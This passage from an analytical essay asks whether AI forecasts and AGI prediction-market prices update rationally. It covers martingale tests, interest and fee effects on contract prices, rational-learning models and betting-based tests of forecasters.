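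The superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament were at first 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, apparently because they hadn't noticed Minerva. They raised their forecasts during the tournament, and one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The group's final forecasts still gave the actual result only a 9.3% chance.

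LEAP's panellists also had a clear warning, because the Institute published the tournament's results in September 2025, two months before it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro. Their median forecast was still far too low. That miss was also public by the time the Institute asked about METR's horizon, yet nearly all the improvement the experts predicted for the rest of 2026 happened in less than three weeks. The median hides a lot of disagreement between experts, to which Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030.

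The superforecasters may now be correcting more than the experts are. In the spring of 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The Institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. These are expected values from the same people, so they suit Nordhaus's tests better than most AI forecasts do, but a test of serial correlation needs at least one more round.

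Todd thinks he had corrected himself by the end of 2025. Earlier that year he was unsure whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024, so he often forecast a value halfway between it and the slow trend, which may have been reasonable at the time. He then gave more weight to the fast trend and stopped assuming that scores rise in a straight line. The correction must have come late, because his forecast of 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro dates from the survey that closed on 20 December. His 6-hour forecast for METR's horizon is the best evidence that the correction worked. His forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. OpenAI and Anthropic reached about $100 billion in July, already more than superforecasters had expected by December.

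## Prediction-market prices on AI questions

A forecaster who notices that the Metaculus crowd is slow to update can add only one forecast to the average, but in a prediction market the same person can bet as much as they can afford. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if some event happens costs 30 cents today and, based on past patterns, its expected price next month is 35 cents. Anyone who buys it now can expect to earn 5 cents on 30, or 17% in a month. Traders who see this will keep buying until the price is close to 35 cents, leaving little predictable rise.

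### Interest, risk and fees

Even an efficient price isn't exactly a martingale, because money tied up in a contract could have earned interest elsewhere. Let P(t) be the price, r the interest rate per period, and k the risk premium, which is the extra return that traders demand for taking the risk. If trading is free, an efficient price satisfies

E[ P(t+1) | I(t) ] = (1 + r + k) × P(t).

Suppose a contract pays $1 in four years if AGI has arrived by then, the chance of this is 40%, interest is 4% a year and k is zero. A dollar in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or about 85.5 cents, today, so the contract should cost 0.40 × 85.5 ≈ 34 cents. If the probability stays at 40%, the price should rise to 35.6 cents after one year, 37.0 after two, 38.5 after three and 40 at the end. A tester who reads prices as probabilities would record four upward revisions, even though the probability never changed.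 Multiplying each price by 1.04 for every year left removes this drift. The drift does not arise if the exchange pays traders full interest on the money they have tied up.

If the market pays no interest on the money traders put up, someone who believes Yes has a 40% chance of paying a dollar in four years would pay at most 34 cents for it today, and at most 51 cents for No. Because the buyers of Yes and No together put up the whole dollar, No costs less than 51 cents only when Yes costs more than 49 cents. When Yes costs between 34 and 49 cents, this person has no reason to buy either side, so the market price can stay well above 34 cents without attracting anyone to correct it.

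Longshots can stay too expensive for the same reason. If an event has a 5% chance and Yes costs 10 cents, a trader can buy No for 90 cents and have a 95% chance of receiving a dollar. That is a bargain if the dollar comes tomorrow but a bad investment if it comes in four years. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that Page and Clemen found this pattern on InTrade, an older exchange, where prices were too high for longshots and too low for favourites when the outcome was far off, but not when it was near.

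Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices also allow prices to change predictably. Kalshi is a regulated, real-money American exchange. According to River Markets, a trader there who accepts someone else's offer pays a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), which is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. Traders who post an offer and wait pay about a quarter of that.

Before mid-March 2026, Octagon AI listed Kalshi's contract on OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 at 48 cents for Yes and 57 cents for No. Because No cost 57 cents, someone who bought Yes at 48 could immediately resell it for only 43. After fees, the resale price had to rise by about 8.5 cents for the buyer to break even. A smaller rise could have been entirely predictable without offering a quick profit to someone trading at the posted prices.

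The risk premium is the hardest part to estimate for AGI, since a dollar may be worth more or less to people after AGI than before it. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance, and a dollar would be worth half as much to traders if it arrived, perhaps because everyone would be rich. Ignoring interest, the fair price is

(0.4 × ½) / (0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × 1) = 25 cents.

If a contract pays $1 when AGI arrives by a set date, and the probability of that is 40%, its fair price depends on how much a dollar would be worth to traders then. If a dollar would be worth half as much to them, for example because AGI had made them richer, the fair price is 25 cents and should rise by 15 cents on average. If a dollar would be worth twice as much because they had lost their jobs to AGI, the fair price is 57 cents and should fall on average. A trader who expects AGI to kill everyone gains nothing from winning the bet, as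 AI Impacts pointed out.

### What an AGI contract pays for

Kalshi's OpenAI contract depends on an announcement. Under the rule reproduced in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, it pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the end of 2029. A broader Kalshi contract, listed in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, pays if any company, public or private, makes such an announcement. The company must explicitly claim AGI, and "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" is not enough. Traders put the chance of this before 2030 at 71%. That is far above any price quoted here for OpenAI alone, which is understandable because even a small company seeking publicity could meet the contract's terms by issuing a press release.

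Few people trade these contracts. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) had a total volume of $68,600 by mid-May 2026, after more than six months. Accrue shows $22.5 million in trades, over 300 times as much, on which company would have the best AI model at the end of February 2026, a question that a public leaderboard settled.

Manifold, which uses play money, has the same problem. In its market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, a single bet of 500 units, half the 1,000 the site was offering newcomers for joining, moved the probability from 23% to 15%. Play money earns no interest and buys nothing after AGI, so dollar discounting doesn't apply to Manifold's prices. But a ten-year bet still ties up units that a trader could use on other questions. Manifold's traders compete for standing on the site, which gives them less reason to remove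 a predictable drift than real profit would.

Even an efficient price can differ from traders' average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by Manski in which traders stake everything they have on the side they favour. In that model, a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², which for a price of 44 cents is 19% to 69%. Under other assumptions about how much people bet, the price equals the average belief.

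### Three price histories

Kalshi's price for OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 was 42% in early February 2026, according to Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026). Octagon AI's page listed it at 48% some time before mid-March, and Solflare's listed it at 44% in early April. If Kalshi paid no interest on bets and the payout came at the end of 2029, anyone who thought the chance was between 35% and 51% had no reason to trade at 44 cents.

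In late 2025, The Information reported Kalshi and Polymarket prices between 11% and 15% for OpenAI announcing before 2027 that it had achieved AGI. Polymarket's price was 14% in mid-May 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows 12% on 3 June. If the daily chance of an announcement was constant, a price that started the year at 13% should have dropped to about 8% by 3 June because less time remained. Traders may have come to think an announcement more likely, or expected it late in the year. They may also have left an unlikely outcome overpriced.

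The short-dated contract, which asked whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026, moved much more. In mid-March, Polyguana's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* listed a price of 54 cents, apparently for No, which would put Yes at 46%. On 10 June, Struct showed Yes at 91%. Anthropic had announced its Claude Fable 5 model the day before, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Yes was down to 84% on 11 June, and on 12 June American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend the model.

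Each month has its own "best model" contract, so a chart that joins them is a rolling forecast. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported 70% for Google and 23% for Anthropic on the October contract. These prices therefore can't extend June's series.

### Movement and the bid–ask gap

Anthropic's June price went from 46% to 91% to 84%. Its movement was

0.45² + 0.07² ≈ 0.207,

while its uncertainty fell from 0.46 × 0.54 to 0.84 × 0.16, a reduction of 0.114. Movement was 1.8 times as large as uncertainty reduction.

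But the result depends on which company is examined. Google's price in the same market fell from 29% to 7% and then rose to 13%, so its movement was 0.052 and uncertainty reduction was 0.093. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a question has several possible answers, expected movement summed over all the answers equals the summed uncertainty reduction. For the two companies together, movement is 0.259 and uncertainty reduction is 0.207, which lowers the ratio to 1.25. Neither ratio is evidence that traders were irrational, because the data cover only two price changes and one piece of big news.

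The gap between buying and selling prices can distort the calculation, as it did for the AGI contract. The quoted path of 42%, 48% and 44% has a movement of 0.0052, and its uncertainty rose slightly. But 48 cents was the price for buying Yes, and a seller would have received 43 cents. Using the midpoint, 45.5%, reduces movement by nearly three-quarters, to about 0.0015.

Daily data would make this worse. If each day's last trade is equally likely to be at the buying or the selling price, a five-cent gap between them makes the recorded price 2.5 cents too high or too low. Over 200 days, this noise would add about 0.25 of movement. A tester should therefore use the midpoint of the two prices, though even that can be stale when hardly anyone trades.

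### Published tests

Bürgi and colleagues tested 46,282 Kalshi contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. They regressed the outcome minus the price on the price itself. If prices are unbiased, both the constant and the slope should be zero. They rejected that hypothesis in every category and at every level of trading volume. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The bias seemed weaker in 2025. Discounting can't be the cause, because the prices all come from the last ten days before closing, when interest hardly matters. They can reproduce the pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

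For longer horizons, Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

If a is zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, b averaged about 1 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing, when it was 1.73 for politics and 0.96 for entertainment. With a set to zero, a 14% price at that longer horizon would mean a probability of about 4% in politics and 15% in entertainment, so the probability implied by Polymarket's 14% price for AGI depends on which of the two categories AI contracts resemble. Prices that start too close to 50% move too little and noise makes prices move too much, so the two errors could offset each other and a movement test could miss both.

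Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders overbet Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Markets on AGI deadlines may show the same pattern. Bartlett also found that informed trades move prices more in markets about a single company. An OpenAI employee, for example, could easily know more than other traders about an announcement, and The Information reports that companies are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Such bets make prices more accurate but discourage outsiders from trading.

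Studies of successive price changes disagree about whether prices overreact or underreact. *Prediction Markets?* covered more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign and found that daily price changes were weakly or negatively correlated. DL News adds that the correlation was negative in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets. If that counts every negative estimate, it is weak evidence of overreaction. Even if the markets were efficient, about half the estimates would be negative, and slightly more in samples this short, because the usual estimate is biased downwards.

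Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, found that most of the jump in Polymarket's prices after the 2024 Biden–Trump debate disappeared, but the change after the attempt to assassinate Trump persisted. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) found that Kalshi traders underreacted instead during live basketball games. Compared with a statistical estimate of each team's chances, prices moved too little at first and then drifted further. Augenblick and Rabin found that Betfair's prices came close to the rational benchmark.

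Price differences between exchanges can persist because of trading costs. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Buying Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket at those prices would have cost about 97.6 cents and guaranteed a one-dollar payout. Kalshi's fee would have taken 1.7 cents of the 2.4-cent profit, before any other costs.

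### A test of AI contracts alone

None of these studies isolates AI contracts. Le's classification puts technology launches under "Other", along with celebrity events and internet jokes, and Bürgi and colleagues have no AI category either. But the data exist. Le has published replication materials covering trades up to the end of 2025, and *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites public archives of Polymarket's trades and of its order books, which are needed to calculate midpoints.

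A tester would choose AI contracts by their rules, before looking at prices, and include unresolved ones. Le's Polymarket data contain only resolved contracts, which works for measuring calibration but would distort a test of AGI prices. A contract on AGI before 2030 can resolve early only as Yes, so a sample of resolved contracts would leave out the open ones whose prices have been falling.

The tester then takes daily midpoints, adjusts them for any interest that traders forgo, and subtracts uncertainty reduction from movement. For questions about which company leads, the tester should add up the results for all the companies and treat each question as one observation, because one company's probability can rise only if another's falls. On 13 October, the listed prices for the end-of-October question implied a total uncertainty of about 0.42. At that rate, seven or eight monthly questions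 would reach the total movement of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend as a minimum, though a reliable standard error would require a few years of monthly questions.

AGI contracts will take much longer to test. Kalshi's contracts for 2027, 2028 and 2030 all depend on the same announcement by the same company, so together they provide little more evidence than one would.

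## Sluggish forecasters or a run of surprises

Forecasts can fail a martingale test even if the forecasters used all their evidence well. As the weighted coins example showed, the martingale condition holds under the forecaster's own probabilities, but a tester sees only what actually happened. AI forecasts are even harder to test because almost all of them are based on the same history of progress.

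### Learning a rate of progress

Suppose a forecaster expects AI capabilities to double twice a year, and the true rate is three doublings a year. Each year the forecaster counts the doublings. The count is a noisy measure of the true rate, and the forecaster correctly treats one year's count as exactly as reliable as their original estimate. Their new estimate is therefore the average of the original 2 and all the counts so far. Since the counts average 3, the yearly estimates are on average

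(2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, (2 + 3 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.67, (2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.75,

and so on towards 3. The average revision is upward every year.

The forecaster could not have predicted this. At the start they thought the true rate was as likely to be 1 as 3. If it had been 1, the estimates would have averaged 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25, so the average over both possibilities is 2 every year. When the estimate reaches 2.5, they again think the true rate is as likely to be below it as above it. Only someone who knows that the rate is 3 can say which way the next revision will probably go.

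AGI dates based on these estimates would show the same pattern, with every revision moving the date earlier. If AGI needs 24 more doublings from the start of 2027, the forecaster first expects it at the start of 2039. After one year, 21 doublings remain at an estimated 2.5 a year, which gives the spring of 2036. The next two dates are autumn 2035 and summer 2035, and AGI arrives at the start of 2035.

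Lewellen and Shanken (2002), in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency*, worked out the difference between the two points of view for share prices. Their investors don't know a share's true average dividend, δ, so they use the average of the t dividends paid so far, which we can call d. If the interest rate is r and investors don't mind risk, the share's price is d/r. Investors expect the price to change by zero on average, but the true expected change is

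(δ − d) / (r × (t + 1)).

For example, if interest is 5% and the true average dividend is 5 cents, the share is worth $1. If the first nine dividends happen to average 6 cents, it sells for $1.20, and the price will fall by 2 cents on average in the following year. Investors know that overpriced shares tend to fall, but they don't know which shares are overpriced.

A rational learner's revisions can look sluggish or jumpy depending on how wrong the first estimate was. If the yearly counts of doublings have a standard deviation of 1 around the true rate, and the first estimate is off by g, the product of the first two revisions averages (g² − 1)/12. This average is positive when the estimate is off by 2, as it would be for a sluggish forecaster. It is negative when the estimate is exactly right, because the forecaster first reacts to noise and then corrects for it. The product averages zero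 over all the values of g that the forecaster thought possible.

### Errors that look foolish afterwards

In the early 1980s the dollar was repeatedly stronger than forecasters and currency markets had predicted. Many economists took this as evidence that the market was irrational. Karen Lewis tried another explanation in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange* (1989). Around the autumn of 1981, people in the United States began to hold more money than past patterns implied, which tends to strengthen a currency if the central bank doesn't supply all the extra money.

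The traders in Karen Lewis's model don't know whether the increase in demand will last. They put some probability on the old pattern and some on a new one, and update them by Bayes' rule. As long as they still give the old pattern some weight, they treat part of the increase as temporary and underestimate how fast demand will grow, so their forecasts for the dollar are too low on average.

Under cautious assumptions, the model accounts for about half of the market's underprediction. If traders were learning about a single change, their errors should have died out. But Karen Lewis noted that the errors persisted, so learning could not be the whole explanation. Todd faced a similar problem in 2025, when he often forecast a value halfway between AI's older trend and its faster recent one. Errors from this averaging should also fade as evidence for the faster trend builds up.

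They may fade very slowly. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulated forecasters who predict American interest rates and update perfectly by Bayes' rule. These forecasters don't know how long changes in interest rates usually last, so they have to learn it from the data. Each of the 500 simulated histories covers almost 70 years. The table compares forecasters who begin with different beliefs:

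| Initial belief about how long changes last | Correlation between successive errors (forecasts one quarter ahead) | Slope of errors on revisions (three quarters ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| About right | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too long | −0.34 | −0.53 |

By the usual tests, the first group underreacts to news and the third overreacts, although both use the evidence perfectly. The first group's estimates were still well below the truth after almost 70 years, partly because a permanent change in interest rates and a slowly fading one look alike for a long time. Farmer and colleagues conclude that a test of rationality also tests whether the forecasters already knew the correct model of the world.

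They chose the initial beliefs that best reproduced real forecasters' errors, so they showed that rational learning could have caused the errors, but not that it did. They argue that these beliefs were reasonable in 1951, because outside wartime the United States had nearly always tied its currency to gold or silver, and interest rates had never risen and fallen as they later would. Someone sceptical about AGI in 2020 could offer a similar defence, since earlier booms in AI had ended in disappointment.

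That defence works better for AGI dates than for benchmark scores. Farmer and colleagues point out that people learn quickly about patterns that repeat often, such as the seasons. Forecasters see new benchmark results every few months, so they have many chances to notice a mistake, but AGI will arrive only once.

Having many possible indicators also makes learning harder. *Market efficiency in the age of big data* (2021) models investors who have to learn how much each of many company characteristics matters. In this model, tests on past data will probably reject market efficiency, even though the investors learn by Bayes' rule. AI forecasters similarly have dozens of benchmarks and no agreed way to weight them.

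### Predicting revisions in real time

A stricter test is whether a pattern found in old forecasts can improve new ones. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tried this on professional forecasts for the American economy. In each period, they estimated the relation between past errors and revisions from the data available at the time, then used that estimate to correct the next forecast.

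For unemployment, these corrections made the squared errors 25% larger. They also made growth forecasts worse, mainly because of the pandemic. Forecasters cut their growth forecasts sharply in 2020, and the corrections lowered those forecasts further because they treated every revision as too small. The economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

Interest rates were the main exception. The corrections reduced squared errors by about 20% for the federal funds rate, the main rate the American central bank controls. Interest rates had been falling for decades, and forecasters kept underestimating the fall even as they lowered their forecasts. Of the series Eva and Winkler tested, interest rates look most like forecast AGI dates, which have also moved mostly one way.

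But success in real time doesn't prove that the forecasters were irrational. In Lewellen and Shanken's model, an investor makes an abnormal profit on average by buying a share whenever its average dividend is below some fixed amount and earning interest otherwise. This strategy uses only public information, and the other investors are rational. However, the average is taken over many hypothetical histories with the same true dividend. In the doublings example, someone who always bets that the estimate will rise makes money if the true rate is 3 and loses money if it is 1. We see only one history, so a winning bettor may have been lucky. Eva and Winkler accept that forecasters' errors about interest rates might come from firm initial beliefs of the kind Farmer and colleagues describe.

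### The price of a surprise

A forecaster can't explain away every large change of mind as a surprise, because their own earlier probabilities limit how likely such a surprise was. A rational forecaster at 10%, for example, must see at most a 20% chance that they will later say 50%. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the highest point a forecast ever reaches. If the probability is now p, the chance that it will ever reach a higher level c is at most p/c.

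If the forecaster freezes the forecast the first time it reaches 50%, and otherwise keeps updating until the question resolves, the forecast is still a martingale and its average final value is still 10%. The limit is therefore the same as for a single later forecast, and it still applies when a critic picks out the peak of a chart after seeing it.

Attributing the revisions to learning also means assuming that the forecaster was unlucky. If the forecaster in the doublings example had a normal distribution for the rate, with a standard deviation of 1, they gave a 16% chance to a true rate of 3 or more but only about a 0.1% chance to a rate of 5 or more. If the rate turned out to be 5, the forecaster would much more plausibly have been overconfident than unlucky.

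Carlsmith used the limit in *Predictable updating about AI risk* to question people who dismiss the danger of AI. The philosopher David Thorstad had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never reaching 0.2%. If a very impressive GPT-6 would raise their estimate to 1%, they must think the chance of GPT-6 being that impressive is at most one in 50,000. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, but he also doubts that it makes sense to estimate AI risk at all, and the arithmetic doesn't bear on that objection.

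Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to people who keep their probability of catastrophe below 0.1% because no leading journal has endorsed the argument for AI risk. If they think there is a 10% chance that one will, and an endorsement would raise their probability above 1%, it should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

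As the waterfall example showed, people can still expect to become more worried about AI without being inconsistent, if they expect little early evidence about how dangerous it is. But the rise can't be large. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 4%, and it becomes 5% once AGI is certain to arrive. A person who goes from 4% to 50% as AGI approaches must have learned something besides the fact that AGI is coming. If they expected early clues about the danger, they should have expected most of those clues to be reassuring, since they thought AGI would probably be safe.

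Carlsmith warns against using these limits to defend an old number. If someone's probability has gone from 0.00002% to 20%, the earlier number was probably far too low, and they shouldn't lower the new one just to look consistent.

### How much a streak proves

Most records of AI forecasts are too short for the usual tests to detect sluggishness. A serial correlation estimated from n independent revisions has a standard error of about 1/√n. With 12 revisions this is 0.29, so we can't distinguish an estimate below about 0.57 from zero at the 95% level.

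Economists' consensus forecasts are a standard example of sluggish forecasts, and their revisions have a serial correlation of about 0.4. With 12 revisions, the test would detect that much sluggishness only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 47 revisions, or nearly 12 years of quarterly forecasts. A crowd could therefore pass the test with 12 revisions and still be as sluggish as the economists.

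A longer record makes a steady drift easier to detect, but more frequent readings over the same period don't help. The average revision is the last forecast minus the first, divided by the number of revisions, so the values in between don't affect it.

We can still use a streak as evidence by calculating the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the streak if the forecasters are sluggish divided by its probability if they aren't. A commenter on Gregory Lewis's post guessed that this ratio was about 2 to 1 for the patterns seen on Metaculus, while admitting that the number was made up. That ratio would raise a 50% probability that the crowd was sluggish to 67%, and a 20% probability to 33%. The starting probability affects the answer as much as the streak does, and the commenter also thought that sluggish updating was common among forecasters.

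The ratio is hard to estimate because it depends on how evidence arrives. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines a probability of AI catastrophe that starts at 50% and is equally likely to move up or down one point at each step. It takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. A reply describes someone who also starts at 50%, but thinks the catastrophe could come at any time in the next ten years and expects no warning. This person's probability typically falls by a tenth of a point a week, and has an even chance of never changing by more than one point at a time.

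Suppose a forecast rises by one point in each of ten months, from 50% to 60%. If rises and falls of one point were equally likely, a rational forecaster would produce this streak only one time in 1,024. If instead the only possible bad news was rare and would send the forecast to zero, a rational forecaster would complete the climb 50/60, or 83%, of the time. If a sluggish forecaster would produce such a streak one time in five, the streak favours sluggishness by about 200 to 1 on the first assumption and rationality by about 4 to 1 on the second.

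People also choose which streaks to discuss, and this can make a streak almost worthless as evidence. If rises and falls are equally likely, nine revisions all go in the same direction one time in 256. Among 500 unrelated questions with nine revisions each, there is an 86% chance of at least one such streak even if nobody is sluggish. Suppose sluggish crowds produce these streaks ten times as often. A streak on a question chosen in advance would then favour sluggishness by 10 to 1, but finding at least one among the 500 questions would favour it by less than 1.2 to 1.

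The Metaculus AGI forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. They became famous partly for their large moves, but people would have watched them anyway because of the subject.

### Four causes of the same pattern

A run of upward revisions can come from sluggishness, ordinary learning, initial overconfidence, or a trend that keeps accelerating. The table shows how each might look in the doublings example, where all four forecasters start at 2.

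| Forecaster | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sluggish: learns in year 1 that the rate is 3, but moves only halfway to 3 each year | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Learner: counts three doublings every year | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.80 |
| Overconfident: sees the same counts, but treats the original estimate as worth four years of data | 2.20 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Learner who assumes a constant rate, but counts 3, 4, 5 and then 6 doublings | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.00 |

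The first two rows are nearly the same, and real forecasts are too noisy for a tester to tell the two forecasters apart by the numbers alone. The sluggish forecaster keeps revising in years 2 to 4 although nothing new has happened, while the learner revises only after another count. So a tester should check whether forecasts keep moving when there is no news, and whether large revisions follow news with a known date. Forecasters' published reasons can help, although people can usually find some reason for any revision.

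Bettors can also exploit sluggishness. Anyone who has read the first report can bet that the sluggish forecast will rise again, without waiting for more evidence. If bettors repeatedly make money this way on unrelated questions, luck becomes a poor explanation. A bettor would have to know something the learner doesn't to beat the learner.

A learner's revisions should also shrink, because each new year adds less to what they already know. In the table, the learner's average revision falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in four years. Gradual learning about a fixed rate can't explain a sudden, very large revision by someone who has followed AI for a decade. The news was extraordinary, the world had changed, or they had been ignoring evidence.

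The overconfident forecaster is easiest to recognise from their stated uncertainty. If the yearly counts have a standard deviation of 1, this forecaster's first 90% interval for the true rate is 1.2 to 2.8, which excludes the actual value of 3. The learner's interval, 0.4 to 3.6, includes it. One miss means little, but a well-calibrated forecaster will miss on four or more of ten unrelated questions only about 1% of the time. In Steinhardt's benchmark contest, two of the first four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Well-calibrated forecasters would miss at least two of four about 5% of the time if the results were independent, but the two misses were on related benchmarks.

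If the trend accelerates, revisions don't shrink. In the last row of the table, the yearly counts exceed the forecasts by 1, then 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The forecaster has a good excuse for the first of these surprises, and perhaps for the second. After that, they should suspect that the rate isn't constant, and they are ignoring evidence if they keep averaging all the years equally. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, which is the kind of correction an accelerating trend would require.

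### Tests by betting

People follow AI forecasts continually and tend to complain when a chart looks bad, which makes ordinary statistical tests unreliable. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 14% of the time if someone runs it at five evenly spaced points as the data come in, and about 19% at ten. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

Tests by betting avoid this problem. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's odds. Before each revision, the tester can buy a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, or one that pays $1 if it doesn't, at the price implied by the current forecast. After the revision, they sell it at the new price. They can't borrow, so they can't lose more than they have.

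If the forecasts are a martingale, every bet has an expected profit of zero, so the tester's money is also a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money will ever reach $20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check it every day and stop at any time. If it reaches $20, they can reject the hypothesis that the forecasts are a martingale at the usual 5% level.

Someone who spends all their money on a contract at price p and sells it at price q multiplies their money by q/p. A climb from 10% to 50% turns $1 into $5, which is another way to see why its probability is at most 20%. But a climb from 50% to 90% can turn $1 into at most $1.80, however many steps it takes. A one-way climb on a single question is therefore weak evidence against a forecaster unless it started from a low probability.

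Repeated swings are much stronger evidence. A reader of Carlsmith considered a person whose probability keeps going from 20% to 30% and back. A bettor who expects this can bet on the event at 20%, multiplying their money by 30/20 when the probability rises, then bet against it at 30%, multiplying their money by 80/70 when the probability falls. Ten round trips would turn $1 into about $219, so a rational person should have thought such a sequence less than 0.5% likely.

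The tester has to choose each bet before seeing the revision. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, so a dollar bet on that result would have become $43. But picking that question out of the tournament afterwards would be cheating. A dollar divided equally among the first 38 questions to resolve would have become only $1.14.

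A tester who is unsure which pattern to look for can split the dollar between strategies, betting half on trends continuing and half on trends reversing, and the total is still a martingale. If several critics keep separate accounts, the average of those accounts is also a valid test, but picking out the richest critic's account is not.

The tester can also carry winnings from one year's benchmark forecasts to the next year's. This is valid even if the same AI progress drives both results, because the forecasters knew the first result when they made the second forecast.

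A betting test is also fairly lenient towards rational learners. Suppose the count in the doublings example is 3 every year, and a bettor knows the true rate from the start. The bettor bets each year at the odds implied by the learner's full distribution for the next count, and would turn $1 into about $2.90 after three years and $5.20 after ten. Against someone who stayed certain that the rate was 2, the bettor would reach $20 in six years. Nobody can run this test on median dates alone, though, because they don't give the odds for a bet on the next revision.
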